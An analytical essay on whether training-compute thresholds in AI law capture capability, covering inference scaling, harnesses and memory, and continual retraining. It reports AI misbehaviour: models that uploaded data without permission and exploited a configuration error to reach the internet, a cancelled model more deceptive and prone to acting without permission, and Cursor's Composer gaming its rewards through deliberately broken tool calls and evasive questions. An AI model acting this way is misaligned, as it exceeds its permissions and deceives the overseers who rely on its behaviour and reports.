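The decision supports the view that size matters, since OpenAI held back its larger runs for longer and used smaller ones to gather evidence about how its models behaved. But its rules base protections on capability. It requires monitoring in reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model "of Sol capability or higher", and its strictest security applies to Astra and to models built for cyber work. OpenAI also kept some small experimental runs on hold after the large one had resumed. Neither announcement gives a number of operations at which these precautions start.

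OpenAI was also concerned about reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model may run code and use tools, so it can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. A cumulative count doesn't distinguish this stage from pre-training. It also omits the operations performed in the July test, since testing doesn't change the weights. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes further cases from training and evaluation, including one in which a model uploaded research data to the internet without permission.

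OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 29 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that call for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and acknowledged that AI developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those used by airlines and nuclear plants. By November, it required one safety review before a model could move from training to employee use and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

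Anthropic drew a different conclusion, saying that its guardrails already prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Part of OpenAI's problem was weak containment, which training compute doesn't measure either. The same run would have been less dangerous on better isolated machines.

The laws are only partly suited to risks at this stage. Large developers send California summaries of internal risks, but the main disclosure under the state's law comes only at release. OpenAI's document for complying with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act describes a risk process that applies to released models. The process covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they circumvent oversight.

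OpenAI cancelled the September release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, because it was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and more inclined to act without permission. The company hopes to give the same base model more reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This additional post-training could make the replacement behave quite differently from the cancelled model while adding little to the operation count.

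## Reasoning models: capability bought with computation at the time of use

Extra reinforcement learning adds at least a little to a model's operation count, but running the finished model adds nothing under either the European or the American thresholds, however long it spends on a question. Yet the same model can give much better answers when it uses more computation to produce them, which researchers call inference scaling.

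### Three ways to spend more

The simplest way to get more capability from compute at the time of use is to let the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each extra token takes about two operations per active weight. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces a chart from OpenAI's announcement of o1 in which the model's AIME score rises with the compute used per question.

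A developer or user can also have the model make many attempts and then select one. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 30 is right is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79 per cent. But someone still has to recognise the right one. Picking the most common answer often fails on hard questions, because the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

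A checker removes that difficulty. If a program can run the code or verify the proof, one success in a thousand attempts is enough, and each failure can guide the next attempt. AlphaGo Zero searched in a similar way, using its network's estimate of who was winning in place of a checker. Ord gives its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, as 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, while the best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

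### One question and a popular service

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have 37 billion active weights, so each token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations. With 10^25 operations, either model could process about 1.4 × 10^14 tokens, nine times as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The table compares the computation needed for several uses with the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used in that pre-training. The table leaves out attention and any savings from reusing earlier calculations.

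| Use | Tokens | Operations | Compared with V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long answer | 100,000 | 7.4 × 10^15 | 1 part in 450 million |
| One very long attempt at a task | 50 million | 3.7 × 10^18 | 1 part in 900,000 |
| A software project | 1 billion | 7.4 × 10^19 | 1 part in 45,000 |
| A service giving 100 million answers of 10,000 tokens, for one day | 1 trillion | 7.4 × 10^22 | 1 part in 45 |
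| The same service for 135 days | 135 trillion | 10^25 | 3 times as much |

A single task uses negligible compute compared with training, even at a billion tokens. So anyone with access to a model can use a thousand times more compute on the few tasks they care most about. The service, however, uses more compute in total than V3's pre-training after about 45 days.

In Ord's simplified arithmetic, deployment uses more compute than pre-training once a model has generated more tokens than it was trained on. If a training token takes six operations and a generated token takes two, the model has to generate three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Leading commercial systems apparently still pass that point, since *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference compute.

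Adding a model's total inference to its training count would therefore mostly measure its popularity. A harmless chatbot with enough users would pass 10^25 operations within months, while the 3.7 × 10^18 operations of one very long attempt at a cyberattack would barely change the total. In a related objection, Ord argues that the present thresholds identify dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use those objects.

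### Ord's argument and its limit

Ord starts from research suggesting that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. His rule of thumb amounts to:

equivalent training compute ≈ actual training compute × (inference multiplier)^0.7

A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 6 × 10^26. Ord rounds this to 10^27 in his example. By the same rule, V3 would need about five times its usual inference to perform like a model at the European threshold, and about 130 times for the American one. If this is even roughly right, a model can be well below a threshold and still do what lawmakers expected only models above it to do.

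Ord warns against relying too heavily on the formula. Extra inference helps most on tasks with verifiable answers or many steps, and much less elsewhere. He also points out that many methods reach a plateau, and that getting past it takes research rather than more compute. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it.

He expected developers to do that research quickly, citing a demonstration in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the compute used by a single model can be increased.

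Capability gained this way is also hard to use widely, because a model that needs 100 times the compute per task can do only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips. This gives some protection against harms that depend on volume, such as mass fraud, but little against harms that need only one success, such as breaking into a particular computer system. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the version of Ord's paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is more cautious than the original about the consequences for the law. Its abstract describes inference scaling as potentially undermining training-compute thresholds, while the original described it as derailing them.

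### Varying the budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured the effect directly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right.

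| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

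The small gains in software are less informative than they look, because those budgets were already large and less than doubled. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that software scores rose by about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench clearly shows Ord's plateau, since using more than 600 times as many tokens barely raised scores. The FrontierMath figure is shaky because it comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

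On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they weren't. Even the lower figure is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, and a user without an answer key wouldn't know which one to trust. When they scored only the first or last submission, results fell on most benchmarks.

The results for cyberattack skills are more worrying, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, and about 8 per cent of tasks took between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about 10 dollars on average.

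AISI also estimated the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. By Ord's rule, that twentyfold increase in tokens is equivalent to about eight times the training compute, which is nearly the whole gap between the European and American thresholds. The rule wasn't derived from cyber tasks, so this is only an indication of scale.

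### A system built from finished models

Selecting the right answer is harder when no program can check it. In ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system for these puzzles without training a model.

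*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a method that collects up to 29 candidate solutions from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models produce some candidates by reasoning in text, some by using pictures of the grids and some by writing programs. Three further runs of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates and their reasoning, and choose two final guesses.

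On the organisers' non-public test, the system solved 72.9 per cent of the puzzles at $38.99 each. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 52.9 per cent at $1.90. The system scored 20 percentage points higher at about 20 times the price, though failed requests to overloaded servers probably inflated its bill.

Land's system solved 128 of the 167 test grids in the public puzzles, eight more than it would have by majority vote. For one grid, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and 8 on another, yet the judges picked the only correct candidate. At least one candidate was correct for 144 grids, but the judges failed to choose a correct one for 17 of them. For the other 23 grids, no candidate was correct, although the judges pieced together one right answer from the wrong ones. Perfect selection would therefore have raised the total only to 145. Solving the remaining 22 grids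 would have required ideas that none of the three models had produced.

The law has no obvious way to count such a system. Land changed no weights, so he didn't modify the models under the European one-third rule, and the system has no training total of its own. Any scrutiny has to come through the three underlying models. Land notes that newer single models soon narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, so for a few months his system gave a rough preview of the next generation's scores.

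### Unsolved problems on a fixed budget

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős tested whether models could settle 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that software could check every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of 300 dollars and 72 hours.

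GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Astra's result is unlikely to be luck, because in repeated attempts it settled one of the two conjectures six times out of six and the other four times out of four. Sol's prices are about half of Astra's, so the same 300 dollars bought roughly twice as many tokens, but at this budget the extra inference did not make up for a weaker model.

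More spending helped Astra settle more conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra settled five conjectures at least once across all attempts, some of which used larger budgets and different software around the model. Total spending was over 220,000 dollars, compared with about 20,000 for the benchmark run, which settled two. Counting failures, the first two solutions therefore cost about 10,000 dollars each and the next three about 67,000 each. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, produced no solutions.

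These extra attempts weren't systematic, so they can't establish a scaling curve. One of the three additional solutions came from the benchmark run itself. Adamczewski and Bloom had calculated Astra's costs using Sol's prices because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's, and they later excluded a solution that had actually cost 405 dollars.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a batch of proofs that OpenAI released that month. It lists no costs for those proofs, so it can't show how much of this progress came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.

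### Whether the training count still finds the right models

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's non-statutory code, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference compute. It leaves out California, New York and Illinois, but their thresholds also count only training compute.

Ansari suggests, without reporting any measurements, that repeated sampling or longer reasoning might cut the training needed for a capability from 10^26 operations to 10^24. He would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add controls on how models run. Large commercial providers already use the technology behind 15 of the 20 controls he examines. These controls would help much less with open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines.

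Defenders of the thresholds reply that inference amplifies the capabilities a model gained in training. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim says that scaling inference coexists with scaling training, and that larger models tend to be better at step-by-step reasoning. If so, the models with the most training compute also gain the most from inference, and regulators should still examine those first. In a later study, Heim, Erben and colleagues concede that computation at the time of use is one reason the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

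The 2026 experiments partly support the defenders. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large inference budgets and solved harder tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than the rest. But newer models weren't necessarily trained with more compute, as GPT-5 probably shows, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its totals. The results are good evidence that inference works better on a better model, but they don't show that the better model had the larger training run.

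The reply also depends on how developers test a model after it crosses a threshold. If a developer tests it with 2.5 million tokens per task and an attacker uses 50 million, the test can miss a dangerous ability. Reporting scores across a range of token budgets, as AISI proposes, would help, but a model below the threshold may never be tested.

Ord and the defenders could both be right, because their claims concern different comparisons. The defenders' argument requires the model with more training compute to stay ahead when both models get the same inference budget. Ord's requires only that a smaller model with a large inference budget can reach a level that used to require a larger model. If both claims hold, a training-compute threshold can still work for a law aimed at the most advanced models of the day, like the EU's, but not for a law meant to cover every model that can help build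 a weapon.

To test both claims, researchers would need models with known training compute on either side of a threshold, the same tools for each, and token budgets ranging from thousands to billions. Training compute would still be a useful way to rank models if the plateaus rose with it, but not if they rose mainly with post-training or better software. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B would be a reasonable place to start because their weights are public and their training compute is known, but both would first need the same training in how to reason.

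## One set of weights, two scores: memory, retrieval and context management

ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds reasoning tests, ran GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a task) without changing the model's weights. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from 3 September 2026, gives scores of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

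ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. For each level that a player finishes:

level score = (human baseline actions / player's actions)^2

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline to finish a level scores 25 per cent for it, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels carry more weight, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. The people who set the baseline had never seen the games before, so the score measures how quickly a player learns from its own moves. Astra played 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private, at six settings of reasoning effort.

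| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

### What the harnesses kept

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes that a model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary (compaction).

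OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. With the two features switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the 25 public games and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with its findings.

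The features seem to have determined whether Astra finished games at all. Its scores with the adapter are so close to 100 that it must have finished nearly all of the private games. But ARC Prize counts only 167 cases, including public games, in which Astra finished the same game at the same effort with both harnesses. The private games alone make 330 combinations of game and effort level, so Astra probably left about half of them or more unfinished with the standard harness.

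In those 167 cases, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts increase inference compute, but here the better system used less of it, so a threshold that counted inference as well as training would still not reflect the difference.

The gap is weaker evidence about memory than it seems. Even the standard harness has some memory, because it keeps notes. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness may be removing something Astra normally relies on, and the adapter may mostly be restoring it. Because ARC Prize changed reasoning retention and compaction at the same time, nobody can tell which mattered more. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, but the gap was still over 60 points, so compaction may account for much of it. ARC Prize runs each test once, so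 small differences in the table mean little.

The new model also raised the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed scores from the two harnesses. On the standard harness alone, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7.

A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the test. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without the harness.

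### Improving a system while its weights stay fixed

A model's output depends on its weights and on the text it is given. Software around the model can change that text in several established ways.

Retrieval is the oldest of these methods. RETRO, which DeepMind published in 2021, looked up passages in a large text database while predicting the next words. A typical system today turns each stored document and the new question into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. It then pastes the documents closest to the question into the prompt.

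An agent can also keep notes on its own attempts. After a task, a model reads the transcript and writes down what to do differently, and the software shows it that note when a similar task comes up. Other agents store working code. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved programs that had succeeded and reused them later. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that stores memories, writes reusable skills and rewrites its own instructions during a task.

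Such a store needs upkeep because it fills up with duplicates and outdated facts. In an agent from NVIDIA, the model decides what to remember, and a separate process merges near-copies, reconciles contradictions and deletes memories that are no longer used. Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, ran it with GPT-5.5 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The agent scored 50.2 per cent with this memory and 38.4 per cent with plain text files instead. This isolates the effect of memory better than ARC Prize's comparison does, because the rest of the agent stayed the same. However, each version played each game only once.

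### An agent that learned from its own logs

In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) report a fuller experiment from IBM. They used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications such as email, payments and shopping. The agent gets a request, writes Python code to operate the applications, and passes only if the result satisfies every check.

The researchers first collected 147 transcripts of DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of V3, working on practice tasks. The same model then wrote one to three short lessons from each transcript, 290 in all. It merged the duplicates, which left 191 guidelines, 144 of them each based on just one lesson. The researchers then pasted all 191 into the prompt and gave the agent 168 new tasks.

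The agent completed 79.8 per cent of the tasks without memory and 89.3 per cent with it, a difference of 16 tasks. On a harder set of 417 tasks, completion rose from 60.4 to 72.9 per cent. With memory, the agent used 263,000 tokens per task instead of 148,000, because the software resends the guidelines at every step.

The gain of 16 tasks out of 168 comes from a single run in each condition. Between identical runs, about 32 tasks switched between passing and failing, though the total barely changed. Jayaram and colleagues therefore treat differences of under about five tasks as noise, and the gain is well above that. They also reran Agentic Context Engineering, an earlier method in which the agent builds up a playbook of advice. It added 8.4 points to its own baseline, using 634,000 tokens per task, so IBM's method is not the only one that produces a gain.

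Most of the value was in the details. An early version condensed everything into 12 sensible-looking rules and gained only 2.9 points.

One harmful lesson, drawn from several transcripts, was to keep requesting pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it mistook the first page for the last and missed the remaining results. A person had to rewrite the rule. Jayaram and colleagues say they wouldn't run such a system unattended without some signal of whether its lessons are correct.

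### What the laws would count

None of this is training, so it adds nothing to training compute, and it takes very little computation of any kind. If the practice runs used as many tokens as the later tasks did without memory, they used about 22 million. Assuming that V3.2 has 37 billion active weights, as V3 does, that is about 1.6 × 10^18 operations, roughly one two-millionth of V3's pre-training compute. Writing and merging the lessons would add more, but the total would still be tiny compared with pre-training.

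A rule that counts only computation used to update weights would exclude all of this. Erben and colleagues would also count computation that produces training material, but nobody trains a model on these guidelines. If DeepSeek later trained a model on the transcripts, Erben and colleagues would count the same computation.

Under the European Commission's broader rule, one could argue that building a memory contributes to the model's capabilities, but deleting the memory leaves the model as it was before.

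In California's SB 53, the phrase "other material modifications" follows fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a list, so it most naturally means further training. Someone could stretch it to cover a permanent memory that a developer ships with its model. But the phrase can only add operations to a model's compute count, and adding 1.6 × 10^18 operations to a total of 9 × 10^25 would raise it by less than one part in 50 million. The duty to publish a report on a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model is more promising because it doesn't depend on how much compute the modification took, but it applies only to models already above 10^26 operations.

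The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a product built around a model. The systemic-risk duties apply to models, and a memory store is part of the system. Adding a memory to a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations therefore doesn't trigger those duties, however much it improves the product. The Act does regulate systems, but its high-risk rules depend mainly on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants.

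The Commission could still designate the underlying model, partly on its benchmark results, but it would have to decide which result describes the model. For Astra, the higher score seems right, since OpenAI sells the context management with the model. The choice is much harder when a customer has built the memory. Ansari treats people who build software around a model as a separate group from its developer, and the developer may never see what they add.

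### Whether weaker models gain as much

If memory helps every model equally, their ranking stays the same, but if it helps weaker models more, some models below the threshold could catch up with models above it.

Jayaram and colleagues gave each of five models all the guidelines it had written for itself. The last column shows the gain as a share of previously failed tasks.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Change in points | Share of failures |
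|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 | +2.9 | 38% |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0.0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 | +9.5 | 47% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4 | 64.6 | +1.2 | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 | +11.3 | 19% |

The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, gained the most points, but the second weakest gained almost nothing. As a share of failures, the gains were largest for DeepSeek and GPT-5.5. The weakest model also did better with fewer guidelines. It reached 55.4 per cent when the software selected about 29 for each task, which is still far below DeepSeek's score without any memory.

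Coding results favour the weaker models more clearly. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, gave five models short summaries of earlier bug fixes. The three that solved 31.3 per cent of the tasks or fewer on their own gained 1.0 to 4.1 points. The two strongest lost 2.0 to 9.1 points, depending on the form of memory. Chen and colleagues think the summaries displaced reasoning that the strong models would have done well without them. Another possible explanation is that the summaries came from a shared pool of runs, whereas IBM's models each learned from their own. The comparison was run once per model on 99 tasks, so the size of each change is uncertain.

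*MemoryTax* (2026) finds something similar for questions about long conversations. Mem0, a memory product that extracts facts from past sessions, scored 78 per cent with the old model GPT-4o-mini, against 74 when the model received the whole conversation. With GPT-6 Luna, Mem0 scored 80, against 92 with the whole conversation. With Claude Opus 5.5, both methods scored 95. Because the models compared with Mem0 had the whole conversation available, the result shows only that strong models don't need a digest of a history they can read for themselves.

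Other tests show no advantage for weaker models. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) measured gains of 4.3 to 8.8 points for six models on a test of tool use. The weakest gained 6.4 and the strongest 5.8. Very small models can gain the least. In *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026), their own experience hardly helped them on AppWorld, because most of it was failures. *Memory Tax* (2026) tested a model with 4 billion weights and found that the effect of memory varied with the type of task. On tool use, several elaborate methods did worse than retrieving similar past tasks.

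These results suggest that memory narrows gaps between models but rarely reverses them. DeepSeek with memory roughly matched GLM-5, which had started eight points ahead. Where memory hurts a strong model, its developer can switch it off, so the weaker model closes the gap only by as much as its own score improves. But all of these experiments rank models by their scores without memory, not by training compute, which is what a threshold measures.

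A weak model can also use a memory that a stronger one helped to write. In *Agent Memory Distillation*, small models did much better with a stronger teacher's memory than with their own. *MemCollab* (2026) compared the attempts of a smaller and a larger model and distilled the differences into shared guidance, which raised the smaller model's score from 52.2 to 67.0 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. Memory taken from the larger model alone made the smaller one worse. Using a teacher's memory adds no operations to the student's training-compute total, whereas ordinary distillation adds a few.

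## A coding model retrained from its users: counting training that does not end

Cursor, an American company that sells a code editor with built-in AI models, changes a model's weights after release, which a memory store does not do. It uses its customers' reactions as the training signal. In principle this training never has to stop, so the model may never have a final count of training operations.

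### How users' reactions change the weights

Cursor started with Tab, a model that guesses a programmer's next edit. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignore it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

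0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent, and training pushes the model towards showing nothing otherwise.

The method is a form of reinforcement learning whose calculation is valid only for outputs from the current weights. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new weights and collect new reactions from users before it can calculate the next one. In 2025, these two steps together took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day.

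The retrained Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems mostly to have learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but isn't much of a gain in ability.

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method on Composer, its model for carrying out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, checks that the new version hasn't got worse, and releases it. In a test that compared versions on real users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code. Dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent and waiting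 time by 10.3 per cent. The gains were modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates or operations produced them.

Some of the changes were unwelcome. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed both habits and changed the rewards. The checks before each release test whether the model has become less useful, so they might not stop a version that had gained a dangerous skill.

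### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Composer 2 had much heavier training before its release. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued the pre-training, mostly on code, and then applied reinforcement learning to simulated coding tasks. The model's score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark and from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench.

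Cursor confirmed Composer 2's base model only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, then said that about a quarter of the final model's training compute went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training, The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports. Moonshot's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), also mentions Cursor's "high-compute RL training". For Composer 2.5, released two months later, Cursor put its own share of the compute at 85 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

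These shares come without a total, but the base model's size allows a rough estimate. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion more tokens, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The parameter formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or 2.9 × 10^24 operations, for that stage, not counting Kimi K2's own pre-training. AI Insight Log's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a weak source, reads a Cursor chart as giving the two stages equal shares. If that is right, the base took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations in total.

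Robinson didn't say whether his quarter referred to operations, chip-hours or money. If he meant operations, Cursor's training took 1.7 × 10^25. At eight operations per active parameter for each token (two to write the token and six to train on it), that is about 68 trillion tokens, more than twice what Moonshot used for the base. This is possible, since a single attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. But it is a lot for a start-up, and he may well have meant chip-hours. The last column below assumes he did, and that Cursor got a quarter as many operations from each chip-hour as Moonshot, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

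| Model | If the shares are operations | If they are chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Composer 2 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

The figures in the last column may be too low, because Cursor trained on newer chips and did part of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, both of which increase the operations per chip-hour.

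Cursor meets the European one-third test either way, because it added between three-quarters and three times the base model's compute. It would therefore count as the provider of the modified model. Composer 2.5 is above 10^25 in both columns, Composer 2 might be almost exactly at that threshold, and Moonshot's model is below it. If Cursor offers Composer in the EU, the systemic-risk duties would therefore fall on Cursor and not on Moonshot, unless Cursor could show that a model specialised in coding isn't general-purpose. That would be hard to argue for a model made from a general-purpose one.

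A regulator that asked only for Cursor's own chip logs would miss part of this total, because another company, Fireworks AI, ran the inference during reinforcement learning on clusters in the United States and Europe.

Cursor's daily updates to its deployed models have so far been too small, and the models too short-lived, for the updates to add much to the training-compute count. If "billions of tokens" means between 1 and 10 billion per cycle, and Cursor trains on all of them and completes almost five cycles a day, then retraining a model with 32 billion active weights takes between 1.2 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^22 operations a day. Over the two months between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, the upper figure adds up to 7 × 10^23, which is 3 to 7 per cent of Composer 2's total. Cursor then built Composer 2.5 from the original Kimi K2.5 weights, so it apparently did not carry over the retrained weights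 of Composer 2.

### A model that gets a little training every day

That could change if a developer keeps one model in service for longer or trains it harder. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations before release and 2 × 10^22 a day afterwards. For a model with Composer's active weights, the daily amount corresponds to about 78 billion tokens, somewhat more than Cursor appears to use. After d days:

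total = 8 × 10^24 + d × 2 × 10^22

The total reaches the European threshold of 10^25 after 100 days and the American threshold of 10^26 after 4,600 days, or about twelve and a half years. At this rate, continued training would soon bring a model to the American threshold only if the model started close to it. To get from 8 × 10^24 to 10^26 within a year, the developer would have to train more than twelve times as fast.

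The model barely changes on day 100, when it crosses the threshold, because that day's training adds only 0.2 per cent to the total. By then it has had 25 per cent more training than at release, and if the updates resemble Tab's, its ability may have hardly changed since then. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress given earlier, threefold a year, better methods are worth another 25 per cent of compute about every 74 days. Other developers could therefore match the original model with less compute well before this one crosses the threshold.

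The date is also very uncertain. The European Commission reportedly accepts estimates within a 30 per cent margin. If a provider's estimates are 30 per cent too low, its count would reach 10^25 on about day 314, and if they are 30 per cent too high, its count would have passed 10^25 before release. A model that is retrained indefinitely spends months near the threshold, where errors of this size can put its count on the wrong side.

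The provider also has to decide whether the compute used to generate answers counts toward the training total. Inference normally doesn't count, but both the Commission's general rule and the one Erben and colleagues propose would include generating answers that become training material. The same compute could therefore count as inference at first and as training compute once the model is trained on the answer. If generating these answers accounts for a quarter of the daily operations in the example, leaving it out means the model crosses the threshold about a month later.

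### Whether release stops the clock

The recital in the EU's AI Act refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment". If deployment means the day the product first goes on sale, the count in the example stays at 8 × 10^24 forever.

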